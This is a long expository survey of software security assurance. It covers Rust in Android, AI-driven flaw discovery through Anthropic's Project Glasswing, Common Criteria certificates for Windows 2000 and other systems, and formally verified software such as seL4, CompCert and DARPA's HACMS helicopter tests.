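Google tried to reduce the number of new flaws in Android by writing some of its code in Rust, a newer language than C and C++. Many of the worst flaws in C and C++ code come from mistakes in handling memory, such as buffer overflows. Rust prevents most of these mistakes by combining checks by the compiler with checks while the program runs. When the compiler accepts a Rust program, it has in effect carried out a small proof about it without a specialist's help. The proof covers memory errors but not whether the program does the right thing. Programmers can also mark sections as "unsafe" to do things that the compiler cannot check, such as control hardware. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in such sections.

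Android's developers focused on writing new code in Rust and left most old code alone. Memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20 percent of Android's flaws for the first time, against an industry norm of about 70 percent. This fits the OpenBSD results. If people gradually find the flaws in old code and new code adds few, the total falls without a rewrite.

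Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, puts the density of memory-safety flaws at about 1,000 per million lines for C and C++ and 0.2 for Rust. The Rust figure rests on a single flaw in roughly 5 million lines. Allowing for chance, the true density could be about five times higher, which would still be nearly 1,000 times lower than the figure for C and C++. The Rust code is also young, which is a more serious problem because flaws can take years to surface, as they often did in OpenBSD. Counting methods matter too, since Google's figure for C and C++ is about 150 times the density that Ozment and Schechter found for all flaws in OpenBSD. The exact ratio is therefore doubtful, but it is hard to imagine an error large enough to erase Rust's advantage.

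The single Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in an unsafe section of an image library, and Google caught it before release. Android's memory allocator would have stopped an attack anyway, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible pages, and a program crashes if it tries to access one.

Rust also made development faster. Android's developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes, and reviews took about 25 percent less time. Google therefore got the assurance that Rust provides while saving development time, whereas Honeywell's customers had to pay extra for assurance.

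### AI systems that find flaws

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, to search their own software for flaws. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

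Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its figures from May show where the work piled up.

| Open-source flaws rated high or critical, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a check | 530 |
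| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic reports that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably leaves out the slow cases, since only 75 of 530 had been patched. Much of the 90-day window remained, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Customers of a related Anthropic product used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

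The backlog had grown by 2 November. Anthropic (2026) had by then reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12 percent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. Unannounced patches may explain part of the difference. Some of the reported flaws without patches may not need them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 described no security flaw. Anthropic claimed that 94 percent of its findings were real, but it had also been sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything.

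The security writer Bruce Schneier had complained in June about the lack of patches and Anthropic's refusal to release details. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found "something fishy about the data". Anthropic sells the models, so outside evidence, such as Microsoft's patch counts, is particularly useful. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), citing the journalist Brian Krebs, counts more than 5,100 Microsoft security fixes in 2026 by mid-November. Nearly 1,100 of those came that month, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Whatever the quality of individual reports, discovery has become much faster.

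### Exhausting the flaws or falling behind

Anthropic expects this to benefit defenders in the end. Developers can scan their code before release, while attackers usually have to wait until afterwards. In the formula above, easier discovery raises *f*, and scanning before release lowers *a*.

AI tools also undermine Rescorla's argument by making flaws easier to find. Keeping quiet about a flaw makes little sense when anyone with a similar model can find it. OpenSSH's developers report several cases in which a researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. If *p* rises from 22 to 90 percent, reporting is worthwhile once *C*<sub>priv</sub> exceeds about a ninth of *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

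The surge in reported flaws has not yet produced a matching surge in known attacks. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200 had entered the US government's list of those that attackers are known to have used. But a flaw can be listed only after someone notices that attackers have used it. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese espionage group that had exploited a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix appeared.

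There is a less hopeful reading, because *f* depends on fixing flaws as well as finding them. Oracle moved its main patches from quarterly to monthly, and the US standards institute stopped analysing every catalogued flaw in detail because it could not keep up. Google found at least one operation that can now turn a new patch into a working attack without a human, so more patches mean more attacks on anyone who installs them late. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, has begun to offer customers AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them, which saves time but risks another restart loop like April's.

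A vendor also can't easily tell when no flaws remain. If Mozilla had stopped after the earlier model's scan, it might have thought that Firefox was nearly clean. When a scan finds nothing, the model may simply have missed the remaining flaws. Schell made the same complaint about tiger teams. A proof doesn't have this weakness, so it becomes more valuable as attackers get stronger. AI systems that write proofs may also make them cheaper to produce.

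On the evidence so far, a company like Mozilla or Microsoft, which controls its code and can push updates to users, has a good chance of reducing the number of flaws left in its software. Volunteer projects are already falling behind. The prospects are worst for equipment that stays in service for twenty years and rarely receives a patch, such as meters and industrial controllers. These devices often run a small, fixed set of programs, which makes their software some of the easiest to prove correct.

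## Common Criteria certificates for commercial operating systems

Companies that relied on patching still needed evaluations to sell to governments. Vendors had been putting the same product through two evaluations, one under the Orange Book in the United States and one in Europe under a shared standard that many other countries had adopted. In 1999 the Common Criteria replaced both sets of rules. In January 2000 a new US policy required every product that handled national security information to be evaluated, according to *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), a blog post about the best-known certificate of the period.

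### Separating features from assurance

The Common Criteria has one catalogue of security features, such as audit logs and access controls, and another of assurance measures, such as tests, design documents and proofs. A customer or government agency can combine entries from the two in a *protection profile*, which describes what a type of product should do and where people will use it. The vendor writes a *security target* for its own product, with or without following a profile. The target specifies which parts of the product the evaluators will examine, which features they will look for and what they may assume.

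The standard groups the assurance measures into seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A vendor can combine any level with any features, and a plus sign after the level means the vendor added assurance measures beyond those the level requires. KVM/370, which faced a D rating under the Orange Book because of its missing features, could have claimed a high assurance level for keeping its virtual machines apart.

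| Level | Official name | What it adds | Rough Orange Book class |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Evaluators' own tests of the features | none |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | An outline of the design, the developer's test results | C1 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller testing, controls on the development site | C2 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A detailed design, a sample of the source code, an independent search for flaws | B1 |
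| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | All the security code, a formal security model, a search for covert channels | B2 |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A layered design, resistance to highly capable attackers | B3 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A formal specification, a proof about the design | A1 |

The last column compares only assurance. An EAL4 product may lack the classification labels that every B1 product had. Like A1, EAL7 does not require a proof of the code.

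Commercial laboratories took over the evaluators' work. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory, and a government body supervises the evaluation and issues the certificate. This made more evaluators available, but unlike the Orange Book's evaluators, the laboratories have a reason to please vendors, because one that is slow or strict may lose customers. Member countries agreed to accept one another's certificates, at first up to EAL4. Lipner reports that by 2014, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more accepted the results.

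### The Windows 2000 certificate

Windows 2000 received an EAL4+ certificate in October 2002. Microsoft's *Overview* of the certification explained that operating systems submitted around 1999 were only then getting their results. By then, Microsoft had been selling the next version, Windows XP, for a year.

The evaluation used NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the agency based on Orange Book class C2. The profile requires logins, discretionary access control, audit logs and the clearing of storage before reuse. The agency intended it for protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security" and excluded determined attacks by hostile, well-funded opponents. The profile requires only EAL3, so Microsoft went one level higher than necessary.

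SAIC's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) lists the conditions that the evaluators took for granted:

- authorised users cooperate in a benign environment;
- administrators are competent, and are neither careless nor hostile;
- unauthorised people cannot physically reach the machines;
- every other computer on the network has the same management and follows the same security rules.

The last condition excludes an ordinary internet connection. NIAP, the partnership between the NSA and the US standards institute that supervised the evaluation, published the official account, *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002). It adds the conditions that all the information on the system has the same sensitivity and that every user is authorised for that level. This is close to the "dedicated mode" that Schell had contrasted with multilevel security. NIAP trusted users less than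 SAIC did, and expected some to try to bypass the controls.

The certificate covered three editions of Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further patch, on certain Compaq and Dell computers. It included networking, which Windows NT's first C2 rating had left out, but not email services, web applications or firewall functions. The evaluators ran Microsoft's automated tests on five set-ups, from a stand-alone workstation to a server that manages a company's logins, and wrote extra tests where they found gaps.

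SAIC, a defence contractor, ran the laboratory that carried out the evaluation. It had also prepared the security target for Microsoft, so it helped to define the requirements that its own laboratory checked. Validators from the Aerospace Corporation monitored the laboratory's work.

The profile's requirements led to two disputes. One part called for a filter that records only selected events, and another for a way to search the log afterwards. Windows 2000 met only the second requirement. NIAP ruled that either was enough, because the profile was meant to offer a choice but the Common Criteria's format had no way to express "or". The profile also required tests of the underlying hardware. Microsoft and the laboratory argued that this did not apply because the hardware was part of the evaluated product, and NIAP eventually agreed. Schaefer remembered Orange Book interpretations as always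 adding requirements, but both NIAP rulings made the evaluation easier to pass.

### Shapiro's critique

The critic in the blog post's title was Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins University. Within days of Microsoft's announcement, he told customers in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that a rigorous government process had confirmed what security experts had said for years, that Windows was hopelessly insecure.

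He first argued that an assurance level means nothing without the protection profile. If a customer needs a program that paints the screen black, a program that paints it red is useless, however high its level. This is correct, and the 2004 blog post makes the same point.

Shapiro mainly complained that the profile was too weak. In practice, he said, this meant that users should not connect the computer to the internet, should not use email, and should not install software unless they completely trusted its developer. The security target supports the first two recommendations. The third relies on a doubtful reading of the profile, whose warning about "malicious system development" most naturally refers to the people who build the operating system. It is still sound advice, because discretionary controls are weak against Trojan horses. Shapiro allowed that Microsoft may have had no better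 profile to choose. According to the blog post, a more demanding one based on B1 already existed, but Microsoft could not have hoped to meet it.

He wrongly claimed that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. The security target required Microsoft to hand over the source code for a selected part of the security functions, and the evaluators decided how large that sample should be. Microsoft's announcement exaggerated the scrutiny by crediting the laboratory with "exhaustive testing at the source-code level" (Microsoft, 2002), when the evaluation required only a sample of the code.

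The evaluators tested the security features of Windows 2000 and tried to break in, so Shapiro went too far when he also claimed that EAL4 reflects a lot of paperwork and reveals nothing about the quality of the software. However, the evaluators only had to show that Windows 2000 could resist attackers with "low attack potential", the weakest category. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a buffer overflow in the Windows service that handles requests from other computers. The security target had listed that service among the evaluated components.

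Shapiro had a stake in the argument, since he was developing a research operating system called EROS and predicted that it would eventually reach EAL7. Work on it ended a few years later without a certificate. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, an email discussion, Shapiro (2002) also complained of "grade inflation" in the scale itself. He wrote that supporters of the standard worried that vendors would think assurance impossibly difficult, so they exaggerated what the levels achieved and played down the importance of the higher ones. The NSA had not published guidelines for higher-level evaluations, because nobody was asking for them.

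### Whether buyers could use the answer

Defenders of the Common Criteria replied that a certificate shows only that a product meets its security target. The 2004 blog post advised buyers to look up the target and check it against their needs, and did not blame the standard if they compared products by level alone. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) defended the certificate as evidence that an owner could make Windows 2000 secure, not that it was already secure.

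On this view, Blaster did not contradict the certificate, since the evaluators had assumed that no hostile computer was on the network. The defence is logically sound, but it requires buyers to read a technical document of more than 80 pages. Schell's short list of grades had spared procurement officers that work. Under the Common Criteria they had to do it again, while vendors continued to advertise an EAL number. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) discussed the same assumptions in later Windows certificates. A reader's comment there quotes a company boasting that its EAL4+ was "far stronger than other vendors' EAL4 ratings".

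The plus sign could stand for almost any extra measure. For Windows 2000 it meant that Microsoft had procedures for tracking reported flaws and sending corrections to customers. Those procedures were probably more useful to customers than the step from EAL3 to EAL4, because they provided a way to fix flaws that the evaluators had missed.

### The United States abandons broad evaluation

Microsoft continued to seek EAL4 certificates. Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 received theirs in September 2009, a month before Windows 7 went on sale. By then officials doubted the value of these evaluations. Lipner dates the first questions from national schemes to 2005. Members of the Common Criteria eventually concluded that detailed examinations, with the design documents they required, brought no benefit. In early 2014 the US scheme announced that it would limit itself to tightly specified tests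 of particular features, because broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

Part of the case was that evaluated products had a poor record under attack. Lipner claims that they did no better than other products, citing a 2008 conference talk but giving no figures. His claim is plausible for ordinary commercial products, most of which had EAL4 or less, and it is what one would expect if the evaluators had assumed there would be no skilled attackers. The record is much weaker evidence about EAL6 or EAL7, which vendors had sought for very few products.

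The new approach made evaluations more realistic. The threats in the newer operating system profile in Common Criteria's *PP Reference* include attackers on the network, compromised applications and people with brief physical access. The profile also requires some of the defences that Microsoft had adopted to limit the damage from flaws, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses. Laboratories run the same prescribed tests on every product, so buyers can compare the results. Evaluations are also shorter, so they are more likely to finish while the product is still on sale.

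In exchange, the United States gave up independent study of an operating system's detailed design and source code. A functional test shows that a feature works when used as expected. For example, a tester can confirm that a login program accepts the right password and rejects a few wrong ones. Ken Thompson's corrupted login program would pass, because the tester would not know which extra password to try. A vendor with a much better design also cannot show it, since every product that passes gets the same result.

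### A kernel certified against serious attackers

In September 2008, Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B received an EAL6+ certificate, the highest level any operating system had reached. It is a separation kernel, which divides one computer into partitions that can communicate only through approved channels. Aircraft manufacturers use it to run several programs on one processor without letting a fault in one disrupt the others.

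The NSA wrote this evaluation's profile to address determined, well-funded attackers, whom the Windows profile had excluded. The developers had to supply a formal model and a proof that partitions could affect one another only through approved channels, a property related to noninterference. Reviewers still matched the most detailed formal description to the source code by hand, as A1 developers had, and NSA specialists then tried to break into the system.

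The certificate covered the kernel on a single model of processor card. A customer who wanted a file system or a network connection had to add software that the evaluators had not examined. In 2011 the NSA withdrew the profile, saying that meeting it did not by itself give enough confidence in a larger system built around the kernel. The agency was right about that limit, but a trustworthy kernel would still have reduced the amount of software the customer had to check.

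### Certificates today

The international agreement also became narrower in 2014, and members now automatically accept one another's certificates only up to EAL2, unless the product follows a profile they wrote together. The 2022 edition of the standard keeps the seven levels but moves them into a separate part with other ready-made packages. It also adds rules for "exact conformance", which prevent a vendor from claiming more or less than a profile contains.

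The European Union uses the Common Criteria in its voluntary certification scheme, the EUCC, which began to replace national schemes in February 2025. Certificates last up to five years, and vendors must deal with new flaws during that time. The scheme labels each certificate "substantial" or "high", depending on the strength of the attackers that the evaluators imitated. The "high" label starts at "enhanced-basic" attack potential, the second-lowest of the standard's four categories, so a buyer who sees only the label could easily expect testing against stronger attackers. An ordinary EAL4 evaluation includes testing at the same level.

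Operating systems now hold certificates of both types. Microsoft and Red Hat have put recent versions of Windows and Red Hat Enterprise Linux through the narrow US evaluation, which assigns no assurance level. SUSE obtained EAL4+ for its Linux server from the German scheme, which also awarded EAL5+ to PikeOS, another separation kernel.

Certificates in the United States now expire sooner. *Comparing certificates*, part of sec-certs' public database, lists a two-year term for a certificate from July 2024. It also gives September 2012 as the end date for Windows 2000's certificate, more than two years after Microsoft stopped patching the product.

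The database also lists STOP, BAE Systems' descendant of Honeywell's A1-rated SCOMP. An earlier version of STOP reached EAL5+ in 2005. sec-certs records a certificate for version 8.8.2, dated 15 September 2023, that cites the newer operating system profile but gives no assurance level.

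## The return of verified software: seL4, CompCert and HACMS

Neither the Orange Book nor the Common Criteria required a proof of the code, but on 29 July 2009 a research group in Sydney finished one for seL4, a microkernel with 8,700 lines of C. A computer checked every step of the proof. In a paper that year, Gerwin Klein, Heiser and their colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier proof of this kind for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

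### From specification to C code

The group described the kernel at three levels and proved that each level agrees with the one above it:

- The *abstract specification* defines the effect of every call that a program can make to the kernel, but not how the kernel produces it.
- The *executable specification* adds the algorithms and data structures. The designers wrote it as a working program in Haskell, a language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated it into the language of their theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL.
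- The *C code* is the kernel that runs. Programmers wrote it by hand to make it fast, and another tool translated it into Isabelle using a precise definition of what each construct in C does.

The scheduler, which decides what the processor runs next, illustrates the levels. Suppose programs A and B are ready to run, A has the higher priority, and program D is waiting for a message. The abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick any program that is ready, or to leave the processor idle. The executable specification searches lists of programs in order of priority and picks A. The C code does the same search with arrays and pointers, so it must also pick A. If a mistake made the C code pick D, neither specification would allow that choice, and the proof would fail.

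Computer scientists call this relationship *refinement*: the detailed version never does anything that the abstract version forbids. To prove it, the group defined a relation *R* that pairs each state *s* of the detailed version with the abstract states *σ* that describe it. They then proved, for every possible step from *s* to a new state *s*′, that

if *R*(*s*, *σ*), then the abstract version has a step from *σ* to some *σ*′ with *R*(*s*′, *σ*′).

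If the C code and the specification match at the start, each step keeps them matched, so every run of the code corresponds to a run the specification allows. The steps include arbitrary actions by user programs, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

As long as the proof's assumptions hold, no program can make the kernel crash, loop forever or overflow a buffer. Engineers can also study the kernel through the abstract specification, which is a third the size of the C code. But a specification can still allow bad behavior. A scheduler that always left the processor idle would satisfy the abstract specification, much as System Z satisfied the Bell-LaPadula definition, though the executable specification rules it out.

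### What the proof cost and what it found

The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Nine of the 20 went into general tools and libraries, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The finished proof had 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C. Much of the work went into *invariants*, facts that hold before and after every call to the kernel. For example, every pointer the kernel might use leads to an object of the right type. The group needed more than 150 invariants and had to show that each one still held after every kernel operation, including operations that seemed unrelated to it.

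Student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had already uncovered 16 defects in seL4's C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places a programmer had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of the kernel tested for zero. The code was new, so longer use would have exposed some of these mistakes anyway.

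The earlier proof, between the two specifications, led to about 500 changes, roughly half of them to correct bugs. The bugs included the more serious design errors, such as missing checks on user-supplied input. In the 1980s, Neumann had argued that design proofs find important flaws, while Boyer and Moore had warned that they leave others undetected. The results support both views, since a design proof alone would have found these errors but left 144 defects for reviewers and testers to catch.

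In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) put the cost of the kernel and its proof at $362 per line. They compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at EAL6, which does not require a code proof. The 2009 paper had given the industry figure as $10,000, which they now called "an embarrassing typo". Even the corrected comparison is rough, because the cost of certification includes evaluators and documents that the group did not need. Still, it suggests that proof no longer costs much more than the older ways of seeking high assurance.

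The group also recorded what happened when the kernel changed:

| Change | Programming | Repairing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing ones | 1 day | less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permission to reply to a message | less than 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

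The reply permission required a lot of proof work because the kernel created and deleted it on the fly, which broke assumptions that many other parts of the proof relied on. The number of lines that change therefore doesn't predict how much work it takes to repair a proof.

### Checking the compiled kernel

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the processor and the kernel's handling of the processor's caches were correct. It also left out about 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines that start the kernel.

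The group tried to remove the compiler from this list by using CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. But that proof covers only programs that follow the C standard, and kernel programmers break the standard on purpose, for example when they turn a number into a memory address. The first kernel the group built with CompCert also crashed, because a script for the linker, the tool that assembles the final program, relied on behavior specific to GCC, the usual compiler.

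The group therefore kept GCC and checked its output. One tool translates each function in the binary into logic, using a formal model of the Arm processor. Automatic solvers then try to prove that the result matches the function's C version. If GCC had contained a back door like Thompson's that altered the kernel, the proof would have failed, provided the checking tools were sound.

By 2014 this worked for every function in the original proof when GCC applied only modest optimisations. With the stronger optimisations that the group normally used, it worked for 214 of 266 functions. The modest setting made most kernel calls 15 to 25 percent slower.

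### Proofs about security

Functional correctness does not by itself show that seL4 protects anybody's secrets. The group proved separately that the kernel enforces integrity, so a program cannot change anything it has no authority to change. This took only about seven person-months because they could prove it about the abstract specification, and refinement extended the result to the code.

Proving confidentiality took about 41 person-months, because code that correctly refines a specification can still leak secrets. Suppose a specification lets the kernel set a public variable to either 0 or 1. Code that sets it to the opposite of a secret bit meets the specification, but anyone who reads the variable learns the secret. The group had to remove every such choice that a user could observe. They also changed the scheduler to give each partition a fixed turn, because the choice of what to run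 next could otherwise reveal what another partition was doing. The final theorem is a form of noninterference.

The theorem holds only under strict conditions, and Klein and colleagues acknowledged that the result was "not an iron-clad statement of security". The owner has to disable all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers must repeatedly check their devices for new events. Devices also must not use direct memory access, which lets a disk or network card write to memory without going through the processor. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, warns that the drivers for such devices can break the kernel's security and need proofs of their own. The theorem does not cover timing channels either, because the model of the kernel does not represent time.

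The proofs also apply only to particular versions of the kernel on particular hardware. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with newer or fuller announcements.

| Hardware | C matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arm, 32-bit, with virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
| Arm, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
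| RISC-V, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RISC-V, 64-bit, real-time version | Yes | No | No | No |
| Intel and AMD, 64-bit | Yes | No | No | No |

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reported the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in the second half of 2026. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* (2021) mentions the binary proof for RISC-V, which the list of configurations omits. None of the proofs covers the start-up code or the hardware that restricts direct memory access. Heiser notes that they also apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. The strongest results therefore do not apply to most servers and laptops, which have several cores and use Intel or AMD processors.

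### CompCert and the Csmith experiment

Xavier Leroy led the development of CompCert at Inria, the French national institute for computing research. His 2009 paper *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes its main theorem, which he called semantic preservation. Let *S* be a source program and *C* the code that CompCert produces from it. If *S* never does anything undefined, and CompCert reports no error, then

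behaviours(*C*) ⊆ behaviours(*S*).

The theorem means that the compiled program does only what the source program allows. This is refinement again, with the source program as the specification. A "behaviour" here is the program's sequence of inputs and outputs, together with whether it stops. The theorem does not cover how fast the compiled program runs. It also does not protect a program that runs past the end of an array, because the C standard leaves the result undefined.

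In the 2009 version of CompCert, the proved part translated a simplified form of C into assembly language for the PowerPC processor, through 14 passes and eight intermediate languages. Leroy proved that each pass preserves the program's behaviour and then combined the proofs. He used unproved code for the difficult task of choosing which values to keep in the processor's few registers. A proved checker examines every answer from that code, and the compiler stops if the answer is wrong. The proof did not cover the parser, the simplification of ordinary C, the assembler or the linker. The work took about three person-years.

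In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah published *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, which describes a large test of compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran each compiled version. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

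"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes three years of testing that found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used open-source compiler. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert was no exception at first. It miscompiled a function that returned the value of this comparison:

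```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so -1 is smaller and the function should return 1, meaning true. CompCert treated the numbers as unsigned, which turned -1 into 4,294,967,295, and the function returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the unproved code that simplified C. Another error arose because CompCert's model of PowerPC assembly language omitted the maximum size of a number in one type of instruction. The assembler rejected the oversized number, so the error could not silently produce a wrong program.

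Leroy responded by extending the proof to C's rules for converting between numeric types. Csmith then found no more wrong code from CompCert in tests that took about six years of processor time. It had found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert's, which Leroy had proved correct.

This is unusually good evidence for formal verification because the researchers put verified and unverified compilers through the same test. Nobody could compare A1 and B3 systems this way. The comparison slightly favours CompCert, which attempted fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM and so had fewer places where bugs could occur. On Leroy's benchmarks, CompCert's programs ran about 12 percent slower than GCC's at its usual optimisation level.

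### HACMS and the helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon research agency formerly called ARPA, tested these methods on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Its successive managers, Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards, described the results in *The HACMS program* (2017). An independent attack team first showed that it could take over an ordinary hobby quadcopter in flight.

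The software company Galois then rewrote the quadcopter's autopilot in Ivory, a language it had designed to exclude memory errors such as buffer overflows. The project also established that the aircraft ignored malformed or unauthenticated radio messages and that genuine commands reached the motor controller, but nobody proved that the autopilot flew the aircraft well. The attack team received the full source code and spent six weeks on the new version without finding a flaw it could exploit.

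The programme's larger aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers moved the software on its mission computer onto seL4. They left the camera software on unverified Linux and confined it to a virtual machine that could reach the rest of the system only through approved channels.

In 2015 the attack team started with complete control of that virtual machine. It had six weeks to reach the systems that flew the helicopter, but failed. During a test flight in Arizona in February 2017, attacks from the camera software and from an infected USB stick disabled or took over some parts of the system, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

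Schell's objection that a failed attack proves little is weaker here than it was in the 1970s, because the attackers had the source code and a foothold inside the machine, and the kernel's proof gave an independent reason to expect them to fail. But the test mainly covered isolation. If the attackers had sent false commands through an approved channel, seL4 would have delivered them without violating its specification. A proof about the software also cannot prevent radio jamming or GPS spoofing.

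### Bugs at the edges of a proof

Csmith had found CompCert's errors where the proof stopped. A study of three other verified systems, published in 2017, found the same pattern. Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several computers and must remain consistent when messages go astray or machines fail. Their paper, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reports 16 bugs:

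| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the system to the network, files and other software | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Proved protocols | 0 |

One of the Chapar bugs came from an assumption that the network would never deliver a message twice. When the real network did, the copies of the data became inconsistent. IronFleet's specification omitted the requirement to carry out each request exactly once, so the proof could not have ruled out a version that carried out some requests twice. The bugs in the verification tools were more worrying, because they could let a faulty program pass verification.

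Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong answers, so the correctness of the protocols would have mattered little to a customer. But Fonseca's team found no protocol errors in more than eight months of searching, while unverified systems of the same type had them. The proofs therefore removed the errors they covered and left much less to test. The researchers built a tool to test the rest, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

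seL4 has had similar trouble outside its proofs. In the second half of 2026 the seL4 Foundation released version 17.0.0 after an audit of unproved configurations and of code in proved configurations that the theorems leave out. It fixed flaws that affected security, and thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of them. Because the audit concentrated on the unproved parts, it was not much of a test of the proved ones. It does show that an owner who relies on the word "verified" still has to install updates.

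### Why these projects finished

The projects chose small targets. seL4 has less than half as much code as the trusted part of SCOMP, and about a sixth as much as Digital's VAX kernel. Attempts at larger programs continued to fail. According to Klein and colleagues, the Verisoft-XT project set out to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, but abandoned the full proof and demonstrated its methods on a small, idealised substitute.

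Provers had also improved and could now handle realistic code, though they did not make verification any faster per line than in the 1980s. The UCLA group in the 1970s had struggled with pointers, and the simplifications that made its proof feasible slowed the kernel by a factor of ten.

seL4 gave up very little speed. In 2009 it could pass a message between programs in 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a commercial relative that used hand-written assembly code. The group had not yet verified the fast route through the kernel that produced this figure. When they did, they found a few defects in rare cases, and the repairs raised the figure to 259 cycles. Further work brought it down to 227.

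The organisation of the work mattered too. At the System Development Corporation, programmers and mathematicians had worked apart, and the specification had fallen behind the code. On seL4, both groups could read the Haskell version of the kernel. Programmers ran it on simulated hardware to try out the design, while the proof team reasoned about its translation and asked for changes when a proof became too hard. This did not slow the programmers, who took little more than half the four person-years that a standard estimating tool predicted for an ordinary kernel of this size.

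The seL4 group avoided Neumann's problem of products changing faster than their proofs by treating the proof as part of the software. After every change, an automatic system rechecks the proofs and identifies the parts that no longer work. An Orange Book rating, by contrast, applied to one frozen version. The group had 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications in 2014, and Heiser now puts the total at well over a million.

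These improvements let researchers finish a code proof, but someone still had to pay for it. Public research money funded much of the work on seL4, and the group released the code and proofs for free in 2014, so companies that adopt the kernel don't have to pay for the original proof. Heiser thinks that only a highly reusable product can justify the effort. seL4 avoided the commercial test that SCOMP failed, so it does not show that ordinary customers have become willing to pay for proofs.

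### Verified kernels in use

The electric-car maker NIO has used seL4 in its cars since the ONVO L60 went on sale in 2024. Other users include SureVoice, a system for voice communication between aircraft and the ground, and unspecified national security systems. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has built an operating system for satellites on seL4, and Neutrality, a company that joined the seL4 Foundation in 2026, is developing a cloud-hosting platform. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON security conference to take over a drone running seL4, and none succeeded. (Trustworthy Systems also mentions more than two billion phones, but these used OKL4, an earlier relative without the proof.)

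The German company AbsInt sells a commercial version of CompCert. The engine maker MTU has used it to compile control software for emergency generators at nuclear power plants. A compiler error in such software could have serious consequences, and the software is small enough that slightly slower code doesn't matter.

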